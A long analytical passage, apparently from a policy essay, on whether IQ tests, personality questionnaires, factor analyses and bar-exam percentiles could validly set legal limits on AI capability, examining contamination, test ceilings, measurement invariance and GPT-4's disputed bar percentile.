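Over all nine subtests, these percentages work out to 284 right answers out of 428 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 406 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the paper, 3.1 Pro had 52 times the odds of a right answer that 1.5 Flash had. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 1.5 Flash had a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, 3.1 Pro would have about a 98 percent chance.

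The researchers conclude that the models' abilities are developing unevenly, with visual reasoning far behind verbal, but this describes the older versions better than the newest. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 percent of the algebra problems presented in words and 28 percent of those presented in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 38 of 39 in each form. In the abstract, they also describe "visual-perceptual organization" as largely stagnant. Accuracy at spotting missing parts stayed at about 54 percent for three versions but then rose to 80 percent. Some unevenness remains, since 19 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 22 mistakes were in completing patterns and spotting missing parts.

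By then the models were already reaching the new ceiling. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the four memory subtests, even with strings of up to 1,600 items. The vocabulary subtest had little room for improvement from the start, because rare words were about as easy for the models as common ones. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues accept that the benchmark probably can't detect progress in future models, and that researchers will have to keep replacing the questions.

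The perfect scores are also less precise than they look, because each memory subtest has only 18 questions. The paper reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 100 to 100 percent for a perfect score, but that interval comes from resampling the model's own answers, which always gives 100 percent when all 18 are right. A model that gets 85 percent of such questions right on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

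The bigger problem for a legal limit is that AIQ compares models with Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of a norm group of people. This avoids the human ceiling, but it means that an AIQ result is not an IQ, despite the name. Congress could forbid systems with more than 100 times Gemini 1.5 Flash's odds of a right answer. That rule would be fairly exact, but it would only limit how far AI could surpass an older Google model, and voters worried about machines smarter than people would have no way to judge it.

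The newest models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are no longer at the frontier. The nearest equivalent for a late-2026 model is a score on a set of abstract puzzle games made by ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a semi-private set, in a setup that let it carry its own notes forward. The run cost about $26,000. There is no table for converting that score to an IQ.

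### Mensa puzzles described in words

Lott's method needs far fewer resources. In early 2024 he showed several models matrix puzzles, which are grids of shapes with one missing. They all failed, but he noticed that GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He then put all 35 puzzles from Mensa Norway's online test into words. He explains in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) that the descriptions were precise enough for a smart blind person to draw the puzzles. GPT-4 took this version twice and averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85. Anthropic's Claude 3, which came out that week, scored above 100.

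The Mensa Norway test gives no score below 85, so Lott extended the scale downward at 3 points per question. On this scale, random guessing gives an average score of about 63.5. Each question has six options, so a guesser gets 5.83 of the 35 right on average, which is 7.17 fewer than GPT-4, which scored 85 (85 − 3 × 7.17 ≈ 63.5). A program that prints random letters can therefore get a score that might point to an intellectual disability in a person.

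Models scored much higher when the puzzles were described in words than when they were shown as pictures. The blog Mr Branding (2025) republished TrackingAI's figures for June 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 scored 133 on the public test in words and 86 with images, and Claude 4 Opus scored 118 and 80. Either score could be defended as a model's IQ. The lower one fits the norms better, because they come from people who looked at pictures. But if lawmakers are worried about reasoning, the higher one is more informative, because the models' main trouble was seeing the puzzles.

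Norms from a picture test may not suit a test in words, even for people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on similar matrix puzzles. The models did better with text than with images, while people did better with images. Nine volunteers solved 43 percent of the multiple-choice text puzzles, while people in an earlier study averaged 81 percent on the picture puzzles. The comparison is rough, because the puzzles differed and nine people is a very small sample. If it holds, picture norms understate a model's IQ on a test in words, because the average person would score lower on that test than on the picture test.

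Even the answer format can change how models rank. When Haznitrama and colleagues let models choose among eight options on the text puzzles, Grok 4 Fast solved 69 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56 percent and GPT-5 solved 54 percent. When the models had to write out the missing piece, GPT-5 came first of the three with 60.5 percent, ahead of Grok 4 Fast with 55.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 with 38.5 percent.

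By mid-2026, AI models had largely stopped having trouble with pictures, at least on puzzles of this kind. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports that in July the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that worked from images scored 136, the same as those that worked from words. On the public test, o3 had scored 86 from pictures in June 2025. Ten months later, the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 on the same test, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). A lawmaker who looked at the picture scores in June 2025 could easily have thought that a limit of 130 would not matter for many years.

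### Memorized answers

Mensa Norway's test is public online, and so are discussions of its answers. A model trained on those pages may give the right answer without being able to solve the puzzle. To check for this, Lott put together a second set of questions that he keeps offline. OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 public questions right in 2024, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, and it kept a clear lead over other models on the offline questions.

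The ranking was more consistent than the scores. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that in April 2025, o3 scored an IQ of 136 on the public test but only 116 on the offline one. AIgazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode Scores 136 on AI IQ Tests* gives scores of 136 and 126 for xAI's Grok-4 Expert Mode. An IQ of 136 is higher than that of 99 percent of people, and an IQ of 116 is higher than that of 86 percent. A ban on systems with IQs above 130 would have covered o3 if the regulator used the public test, but not if it used the offline one.

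It would take a lot of memorizing to produce a gap as large as o3's. At 3 points per question, 136 corresponds to 30 right answers out of 35, and 116 to about 23. If a model has memorized a share c of the questions and solves the others at its usual rate p, its expected score is

score = c + (1 − c) × p

With p = 23/35 and a score of 30/35, c is 7/12, so the model would have to have memorized about 20 of the 35 answers. Most of these wouldn't raise its score, because it could have solved about two-thirds of those questions anyway. The calculation assumes the two tests are equally hard, which outsiders can't check. If the offline questions are harder, contamination explains less of the gap, and perhaps none of it.

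A translation of a question, or a forum post that explains the rule behind it, may help a model as much as an exact copy would. Lott published some of his written descriptions as examples, and those could end up in training data. A model may also have practiced on thousands of similar puzzles, much as a person might take a coaching course. Such practice distorts an IQ in the same way, because most of the norm group had none, though many researchers wouldn't count it as contamination.

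Researchers have several ways to detect contamination. A developer can search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, although this misses paraphrases and pictures, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Outsiders can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare its results on questions published before and after its training data ends. Some test makers put a unique string of characters in their files, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Researchers can also alter a published question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right.

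These methods can show that contamination happened, but they can't rule it out. In court, a developer whose model scored above a legal limit would have a strong incentive to argue that memorized answers had inflated the score, and the government would struggle to prove that they hadn't.

### Secret questions

Benchmark makers increasingly rely on questions that they don't publish. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models by a composite of several tests, gave private questions more weight in September 2026 "to prevent gaming". In October it announced the next version of the composite, the first to put most of its weight, 60 percent, on tests with private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

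Keeping the questions secret helps, but it is difficult. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the tester can't readily verify compliance. A developer can also prepare a model for the test without seeing the questions, by training it on puzzles of the same kind, which programs can generate in any quantity.

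Keeping an IQ test secret also conflicts with getting good norms for it, because everyone in the norm group has to see the questions and could remember or photograph them. A question shown to only a few people is more likely to stay secret, but then nobody knows precisely what IQ a right answer represents.

Secret questions are also difficult to challenge. When Artificial Analysis updated one of its tests in October, it revised questions that were ambiguous or wrong. A company facing dissolution over a score would want to look for such errors, and a judge would probably let its lawyers see the questions, perhaps under a strict order not to share them. If the questions leaked anyway, the government would need a new test for the next case.

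Keeping the test secret also doesn't stop a developer from deliberately lowering its model's score to stay under a limit. The developer could filter everything that resembles an IQ puzzle out of the training data, which would probably lower the model's IQ score but leave its skill at programming or persuasion largely unchanged.

### The top of the ranking

The best models now answer almost every question on the public Mensa test correctly. If each correct answer adds 3 points, answering all 35 gives an IQ of 151. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150 for that model in spring 2026 and ranks it above 99.96 percent of people, which is the percentage the normal curve gives for that score. In April, Pulse listed Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image version of GPT-5.4 Pro at 145 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141, a difference of little more than one question.

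Offline scores are lower but have also bunched together. ETtoday lists several versions of GPT-5.6 at exactly 136 in July, the first scores above 130 on that test, with Claude Fable 5 at 130. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) that models had by then passed 140 on the public questions. The identical offline scores could mean that the offline test also has a ceiling, or just that closely related models miss the same few questions.

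Another site, AI IQ, places models on the human IQ scale. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that the site scored five leading models between 129 and 136 in mid-May. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 131, ten points below its Mensa result from the month before. That gap is larger than the seven-point spread among the five models, so their order means very little. Whether a model exceeded a legal limit set in the 130s would depend mostly on which website was used.

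The score can also change when the model and the questions stay the same. On the public test, o3 scored 136 in April 2025 and 133 in June, a difference of one question. Lott gave each model the test twice in 2024 to reduce this noise. Haznitrama and colleagues found much larger variation on another psychological test, in which the model searches boxes for hidden tokens. On an easy version with pictures, scored from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, nearly as large as the average.

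Benchmark makers deal with ceilings by changing the test. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its index because models were getting nearly everything right. Less than eight weeks later, it replaced or upgraded several more tests. With the October version, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its developer had not yet released the weights. Such changes are reasonable for a ranking, which only has to be useful now. If a statute set a limit in points on such an index, Congress would have to reconsider the number after every update.

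### The case for testing anyway

Tests like Lott's can be useful even if they don't yield a true IQ. A 35-question quiz costs little, can be given to any company's model, and produces a result the public can understand. Lott wrote in 2024 that his ranking helped him decide which models to try and think about AI's capabilities and existential risk. An error of ten points matters little for either purpose.

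The trend he has recorded is probably real, too. Offline scores rose 20 points, from 116 for o3 in April 2025 to 136 for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and answers memorized from the public test can't explain the rise, provided that the offline questions stayed equally hard. Results on the three psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used correlate positively with results on standard AI benchmarks, so puzzles like these seem to measure something about general capability.

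A ranking of models would be the same if Lott published only the number of right answers, but a limit of 130 depends on 130 meaning roughly the same for a machine as for a person. ETtoday points out that the puzzles test abstract reasoning and pattern recognition, but not tool use or the planning of long tasks. This omission matters less for people, because those with high IQs tend to plan well too. A model's planning would need a separate test, and it is one of the abilities that the drafters of a ban worry about most.

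## Whether human tests measure the same thing in people and in AI models

An IQ score of 130 implies that the test taker reasons better than about 98 percent of people. Sühr and colleagues argue that this inference fails when the test taker is a machine, and they call it an ontological error, a mistake about what kind of thing the number describes. A machine's score measures the human trait only if the test works the same way on machines as on people, and that requires evidence.

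Sühr and colleagues make an argument about the burden of proof. They don't claim that models lack human traits, and they accept that nobody could prove a model has no personality. Psychologists know how to meet this burden because they have long had to check whether tests are fair to different groups of people.

### Equal scores, different abilities

The standard model of a test treats each item as a noisy signal of a trait that nobody can observe directly:

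item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

If the trait is reasoning ability, measured in standard deviations from the average person, the intercept is the average person's expected score on the item. The loading is how much the expected score rises when ability rises by one standard deviation. Scores on an item with a loading near zero provide almost no information about the trait.

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the usual definition of measurement invariance in 1993:

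F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the test taker's trait level, and g is the test taker's group. The equation means that once the trait level is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the scores.

A hypothetical test has two reasoning items, each scored from 0 to 10. Ignoring noise, people score 5 + 2 × ability on each item. Models have trained on many puzzles like the first item, so they score 9 + 0.5 × ability on it, but their scores on the second follow the same formula as people's.

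| Test taker | True ability | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total | IQ by the human table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | +1 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 115 |
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 115 |
| Model B | +2 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 134 |

The table gives the person and Model A the same IQ, although Model A has only average ability and should have scored 100. Subtracting 15 points from every model's score would correct Model A's IQ but not Model B's, which the table overstates by only 4 points.

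A real evaluator would not have the column for true ability and would see only Model A's scores of 9 and 5. If the second item is the fair one, Model A's IQ is 100. If the first is fair and the second is unusually hard for machines, the 9 implies an ability of +2 and an IQ of 130. To choose between these interpretations, the evaluator needs items already known to work the same way in people and AI models, which psychometricians call anchors.

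Psychologists check for invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items go together in both groups, metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. With metric invariance alone, a researcher could compare the size of a model's improvement with the size of a person's, but couldn't say which was ahead. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) therefore requires at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer options, before anyone compares human and model scores directly. A legal limit stated as an IQ would have to meet this requirement, because it compares a model's score directly with human scores.

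### Personality questionnaires

Much of the research on invariance in language models concerns personality, which psychologists commonly describe with the Big Five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire on these traits 100 times. Among 470 people, an item asking whether the respondent is inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6 percent. The researchers had to leave out 18 other items because GPT-4 answered each one the same way every time.

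This evidence is weaker than it looks because loadings describe differences between respondents, and here all 100 sets of answers came from one model. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable level of open-mindedness, its answers would vary only by chance, and even a flawless item would have a loading near zero. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. They also report that invariance failed in earlier experiments in which a model answered as a series of different characters, so its answers could vary with the character and not only by chance.

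Lin describes a study by Peereboom and colleagues in which models' answers to test items grouped mainly by whether agreeing with the item counted for or against a trait, regardless of which trait it measured. Some models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

A model that agrees with every item can still have an average score close to a human's. Questionnaires usually include reversed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A respondent who answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3, and human averages on the five traits run from about 2.9 to 3.7. A study that compared only averages would almost certainly find a resemblance, which is why Sühr and colleagues give such comparisons little weight.

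Some results are more favorable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that simulate particular people. When the models were given only demographic information, items grouped the same way in the answers of Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b as in people's answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus differed on several items. This is only configural invariance, however, and a good imitator should reproduce the pattern in people's answers whether or not it has the traits.

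### Answers and behavior

A questionnaire might still be useful if it predicted what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human scales for sexism, racism and moral values. They then gave the models ordinary tasks that could reveal the same attitudes. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and advised people facing moral dilemmas.

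The scales correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores did not predict behavior. For sexism and racism, the models that behaved worst tended to have the lowest scores, and for the moral scales, the correlations between scores and behavior were at best weakly positive. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but show more racial bias in the neighborhoods they recommended.

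Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers the caution that developers train into their models, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the scale partly measures how well a model recognizes a sensitive question. A regulator who used it to decide which models to restrict might well restrict the less biased ones. Some answers also depended on the order of the options. When the researchers reversed that order on the sexism scale, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers.

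Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, which might work better than human tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tried this with 300 items about things models do, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers formed five very reliable factors, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings was 0.09. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters judged it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even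 that could be chance.

So a test can be designed for AI, give consistent results and still fail to measure what its name suggests. But all these questionnaires ask a model to describe itself or state its opinions, and a model can call itself cautious without being cautious. An ability test scores whether the model solves the problems it is given. The failure of personality tests is therefore only weak evidence that IQ tests fail too, and IQ tests need to be checked separately.

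### Ability tests

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Some of the results resemble the two-item example. The models were 75 percent accurate at repeating nine digits, while people were 33 percent accurate. The models were 61 percent accurate at repeating three digits backward, while people were 96 percent accurate. No single level of memory fits both of the models' results, since a person who could repeat nine digits that well would almost never fail to reverse three.

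In another task, the test taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, and models did so for 33 percent. Both made more mistakes on letters chosen to trick them, so a researcher who looked only at the effect of those letters would have concluded that the models behaved much like people.

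These comparisons are limited because the models could still see the earlier digits and letters, no people took the text versions, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models. Some of the gaps also seem to be closing, since Gemini recently got perfect scores on memory tasks. The nine largest models that Hou and colleagues tested were far less likely than the rest to read out a word when asked for its color. But they still reported too many matches in the letter task, so size did not bring the models consistently closer to people.

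### Is there a general factor?

Even if individual tasks work differently in models than in people, the whole set might still measure something general. Factor analysis estimates a small number of unobserved quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. In people, the largest of these, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test results.

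In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and commonsense reasoning. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores. By this standard, a single score summarizes these models' test performance better than an IQ score summarizes a person's.

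Beyond the general factor, the structure of the AI models' scores did not match the one found in people. Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence, but the statistical model built on those four gave impossible negative variances. Their final model had the general factor and one narrower factor that combined knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired by training on similar material.

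An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found no single dominant ability. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but three factors explained the results best. Burnell and colleagues interpret them as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling, which is skill at predicting the next word. No IQ test measures that skill. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at prediction, so a single score would have hidden a trade-off. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor, and the exact number of factors is uncertain.

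The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. Ilić and Gignac's general factor may also look stronger than it is, because they included no tasks of pure prediction and no tests of memory or spatial ability.

Hou and colleagues tested whether psychologists' categories help predict how models perform. They sorted 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tried to predict a model family's result on one task from its results on the others. Using these groups reduced the prediction error by 3 percent, but about one in seven of all possible random groupings did at least as well. In simulated data with groups as distinct as those in people, the real grouping nearly always stood out from the random ones, so the method could probably have detected a human-like structure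 if the models had one.

### Ability or size?

Suppose a teacher gives a vocabulary quiz, some sums and a running race to children aged 4 to 14. The results will all be correlated, and a factor analysis will find a strong general factor that mostly reflects age. Model size could produce a general factor in the same way in studies of AI, which often mix very small models with very large ones.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that psychologists' factor models don't account for a language model's size, so when size affects every test, the analysis treats it as an "ability". In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities influence test scores, which also contain error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model had no dominant general factor. It also predicted results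 on tests left out of the fitting more accurately than methods that estimate abilities from test scores without allowing for error.

The other studies support Kearns in part. In Hou and colleagues' data, the largest component has a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's size, so size accounts for about 64 percent of the differences in that component. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the largest component still accounted for 27 percent of the variation, down from 39 percent. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor has a correlation of 0.54 with size, so size accounts for about 29 percent of the differences in it. The amount and quality of training data could explain much of the rest.

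### A dispute over analogies

Factor studies compare whole tests, but psychologists can also study whether machines solve one kind of question the way people do. The best-known argument of this kind is about analogies and comes from Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote a text version of Raven's matrices, a picture test that many psychologists consider one of the best measures of reasoning on new problems. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing. GPT-3 did better on average than 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, though the best student got everything right. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.9 times the students' when producing the answer and 6.3 times theirs when choosing from a list.

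In Webb and colleagues' study, the students' error rates on the digit problems were close to those of people on the picture version, so the two versions seemed to test much the same reasoning. GPT-3 scored highly, and it tended to make more errors on the kinds of problem that the students also found difficult. That shared pattern is some evidence for invariance, because there is no obvious reason why a program that merely recognized familiar text would have trouble with the same problems as people.

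However, the sizes of the difficulties did not match. Some problems required combining sets of digits, and the researchers made half of these harder by scrambling the digits' positions. Scrambling cut the students' odds of a right answer roughly in half and GPT-3's by about 94 percent. An item that becomes much harder for a machine than for people can't have the same intercept for both.

Webb and colleagues also used letter strings, asking, for example, what *i j k l* becomes if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*. Most people answer *i j k m*. GPT-3 again outscored the students on average, but critics suspected that it was relying on the familiar alphabet. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), shuffled the alphabet, as did Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell in an early 2024 paper. If *b* and *u* trade places, the letter after *t* is *b*, so *q r s t* should become *q r s b*. Someone who understands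 the analogy can adapt to the new order, but a system that has only learned the usual one will tend to answer *q r s u*.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the critics had mistaken a weakness in counting for a weakness in reasoning. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver must keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. A version of GPT-4 that could count reliably by writing and running code was able to solve the altered problems.

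Later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) reported a larger set of experiments. Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 people and three models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on the letter problems. To vary the problems, they reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about as well as before, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On harder problems, both people and models did badly, with or without the changes. The models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked only for that, which counts against the counting explanation, at least for problems that need only one step.

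Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, which supports Webb and colleagues. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner made no difference to people but caused another sharp drop in the models' performance. Counting can't easily explain that drop. A defender of Webb and colleagues could reply that these models generate text from left to right, so a gap in the middle of a grid may be hard for them for reasons unrelated to analogy.

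The two sides mostly agree that the altered problems are harder for the models than for people, but they disagree about which problems are fair. The evaluator of Model A had the same difficulty deciding whether its 9 or its 5 reflected its ability. More data of the same kind won't necessarily settle the disagreement, because it depends on whether "analogical reasoning" should include tracking positions. Those who think it should will trust the altered problems over the originals. A regulator would also have to decide whether a model that needs to run code has passed.

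The models in the dispute are long out of date. Lewis and Mitchell excluded models trained to reason step by step, and the best models of late 2026 would probably solve both versions of the problems. That would remove the evidence for a difference between people and models, but it would not show that they solve the problems in the same way.

### The case for a scale of AI ability

The strongest argument for some kind of ability score is that models' results on different tests correlate more closely than people's do. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the general factor accounts for 94 percent of the variation in a composite of their 12 tests. If larger models can do more, a score that rises with model size may still be measuring ability correctly. Similarly, older children do better on arithmetic tests largely because they are older, and their higher scores reflect a real difference in ability.

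Sühr and colleagues accept part of this argument, agreeing that rankings of models trained on the same data often hold up when researchers write a new set of questions. But the exact percentages change, and a legal limit would depend on those. The correlations may also weaken once developers have a reason to break them. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. A developer who trained a model only on law would raise its average score, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

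Still, a careful evaluator could deal with much of this by using many tests, weighting them sensibly and replacing them often. The result would be a scale with its own reference group, such as several hundred models available on a fixed date.

Such a scale would measure differences between AI models but would not show where people fall on it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, half the models were small, with fewer than about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A model scoring two standard deviations above the sample's average would be far ahead of mostly small models, and its score could correspond to almost any human IQ.

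Converting one scale into the other would require tests that both people and models had taken. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit because both thermometers respond to the same quantity, so any two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, give the same formula. A formula for converting between people's and models' scores would depend on the tests chosen. In Hou and colleagues' data, the average model is well above the average person at repeating nine digits but well below at reversing three. An evaluator who lined up the scales using the repeating task would conclude that the average model had a better memory than most people, while one who used the reversing task would conclude the opposite.

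## Professional and school exams

An exam can be useful in law without measuring intelligence or any other hidden trait. American states use the bar exam to decide who may practice as a lawyer, and a legislature could also use it to forbid AI systems that outscore too many human candidates. This would have some advantages over a limit on IQ. Tens of thousands of people sit the bar exam every July, compared with 2,020 in the norm group of the adult Wechsler test, and the states already agree on roughly what counts as a pass. Legislators could also learn from an earlier case, because OpenAI published a bar exam result for GPT-4 in 2023 and researchers then argued about what it meant.

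### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and law professors repeated the figure widely.

Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which has two halves worth 200 points each. Candidates spend six hours answering 200 multiple-choice questions and another six on written work. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice and 140 on writing, for a total of 298. Most of the states that use the exam pass candidates who score at least 270.

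Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles for total scores, and OpenAI cited sources for its other exam percentiles but not for this one. The most likely source is a footnote by Daniel Katz and the other researchers who ran the simulated exam that mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

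The same bar exam score ranks higher against February candidates than against July candidates. Most candidates take the exam in July, soon after law school, and many of those who take it in February failed the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 270, just enough to pass in most states, is higher than the scores of 58 percent of candidates.

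### Four percentiles for one score

On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score of 298 falls to about the 68th percentile. Even the July group includes repeat takers, who make up about 23 percent of July candidates nationally and average 16 points less than first-time takers on the multiple-choice half of the exam.

Nobody publishes the distribution of scores for first-time candidates, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed a normal curve and took the mean from official data, which give 143.8 points for multiple choice. The examiners scale the written half to match, so the mean total is 287.6. He then worked out the spread from New York's passing score and pass rate:

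standard deviation = (passing score − mean) / z

Here z is the point on the normal curve that has the failing share of candidates below it. The percentiles he published imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 therefore scored (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

Not everyone who takes the exam becomes a lawyer. Of 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and fail, while about 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 69 who pass, of whom 31 did worse than GPT-4, and 31/69 is 45 percent. (The paper's abstract has 48 percent, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

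| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. If Congress had banned systems that scored above the 65th percentile of bar candidates, GPT-4 would have been illegal according to the July chart but legal according to the estimate for first-time candidates. A ban on systems that beat the typical candidate would have covered GPT-4, but a ban on systems that beat the typical successful candidate would not.

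Katz and his colleagues reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The dispute is hard to settle factually because each percentile fairly describes how GPT-4 compares with some group. Martínez says in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* that first-time candidates are the right group in general, and that those who pass are the right group for a comparison with actual lawyers. That seems sensible, but a drafter who wrote only "the top 10 percent of test takers" would leave the courts to choose the comparison group.

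A limit set in points would avoid the problem, because the examiners adjust scores for the difficulty of each sitting. A score of 298 should mean about the same in February as in July, regardless of who else takes the exam. But someone would have to justify the number, and the only score with an agreed meaning is the passing score. GPT-4 exceeded that by 28 points in 2023, so a law against AI that can pass the bar exam would have banned a model that millions of people went on to use for homework and email.

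### Essays, graders and prompts

GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the exam differed more than most people's would. Compared with candidates who passed, it was well above average at multiple choice and near the bottom at writing. Its writing percentile, the 15th, is probably a little too low, because Martínez counted everyone who scored below 135 on writing as having failed, although a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Still, writing is closer to lawyers' daily work, so a legislature worried about machines replacing lawyers might reasonably look at the writing score alone, which would have given it little reason for concern in 2023.

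The writing score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Martínez ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half 50 times, and it averaged 75.6 percent correct, almost exactly the original 75.7 percent. The essays need human graders. Official graders follow a detailed rubric and train on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and his colleagues, some of whom were lawyers, instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers released by Maryland, and the marks those answers received are not public. They also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers who later graded blinded samples gave equal or higher marks. If the true writing score was 9 points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half but would still have passed the exam comfortably.

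Even on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's score depended on how Martínez prompted it. It got 70.9 percent right when he simply asked for answers, and 79.5 percent when he told it that it was taking the bar exam and showed it sample questions with worked answers. Those results convert to about 150 and 164 points, or the 48th and 82nd percentiles of candidates who passed. The same model can therefore score slightly below the typical new lawyer or well above, depending on a few paragraphs in the prompt. Examiners of human candidates don't face a comparable choice, because everyone who sits the bar exam already knows what it is.

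### Perfect scores

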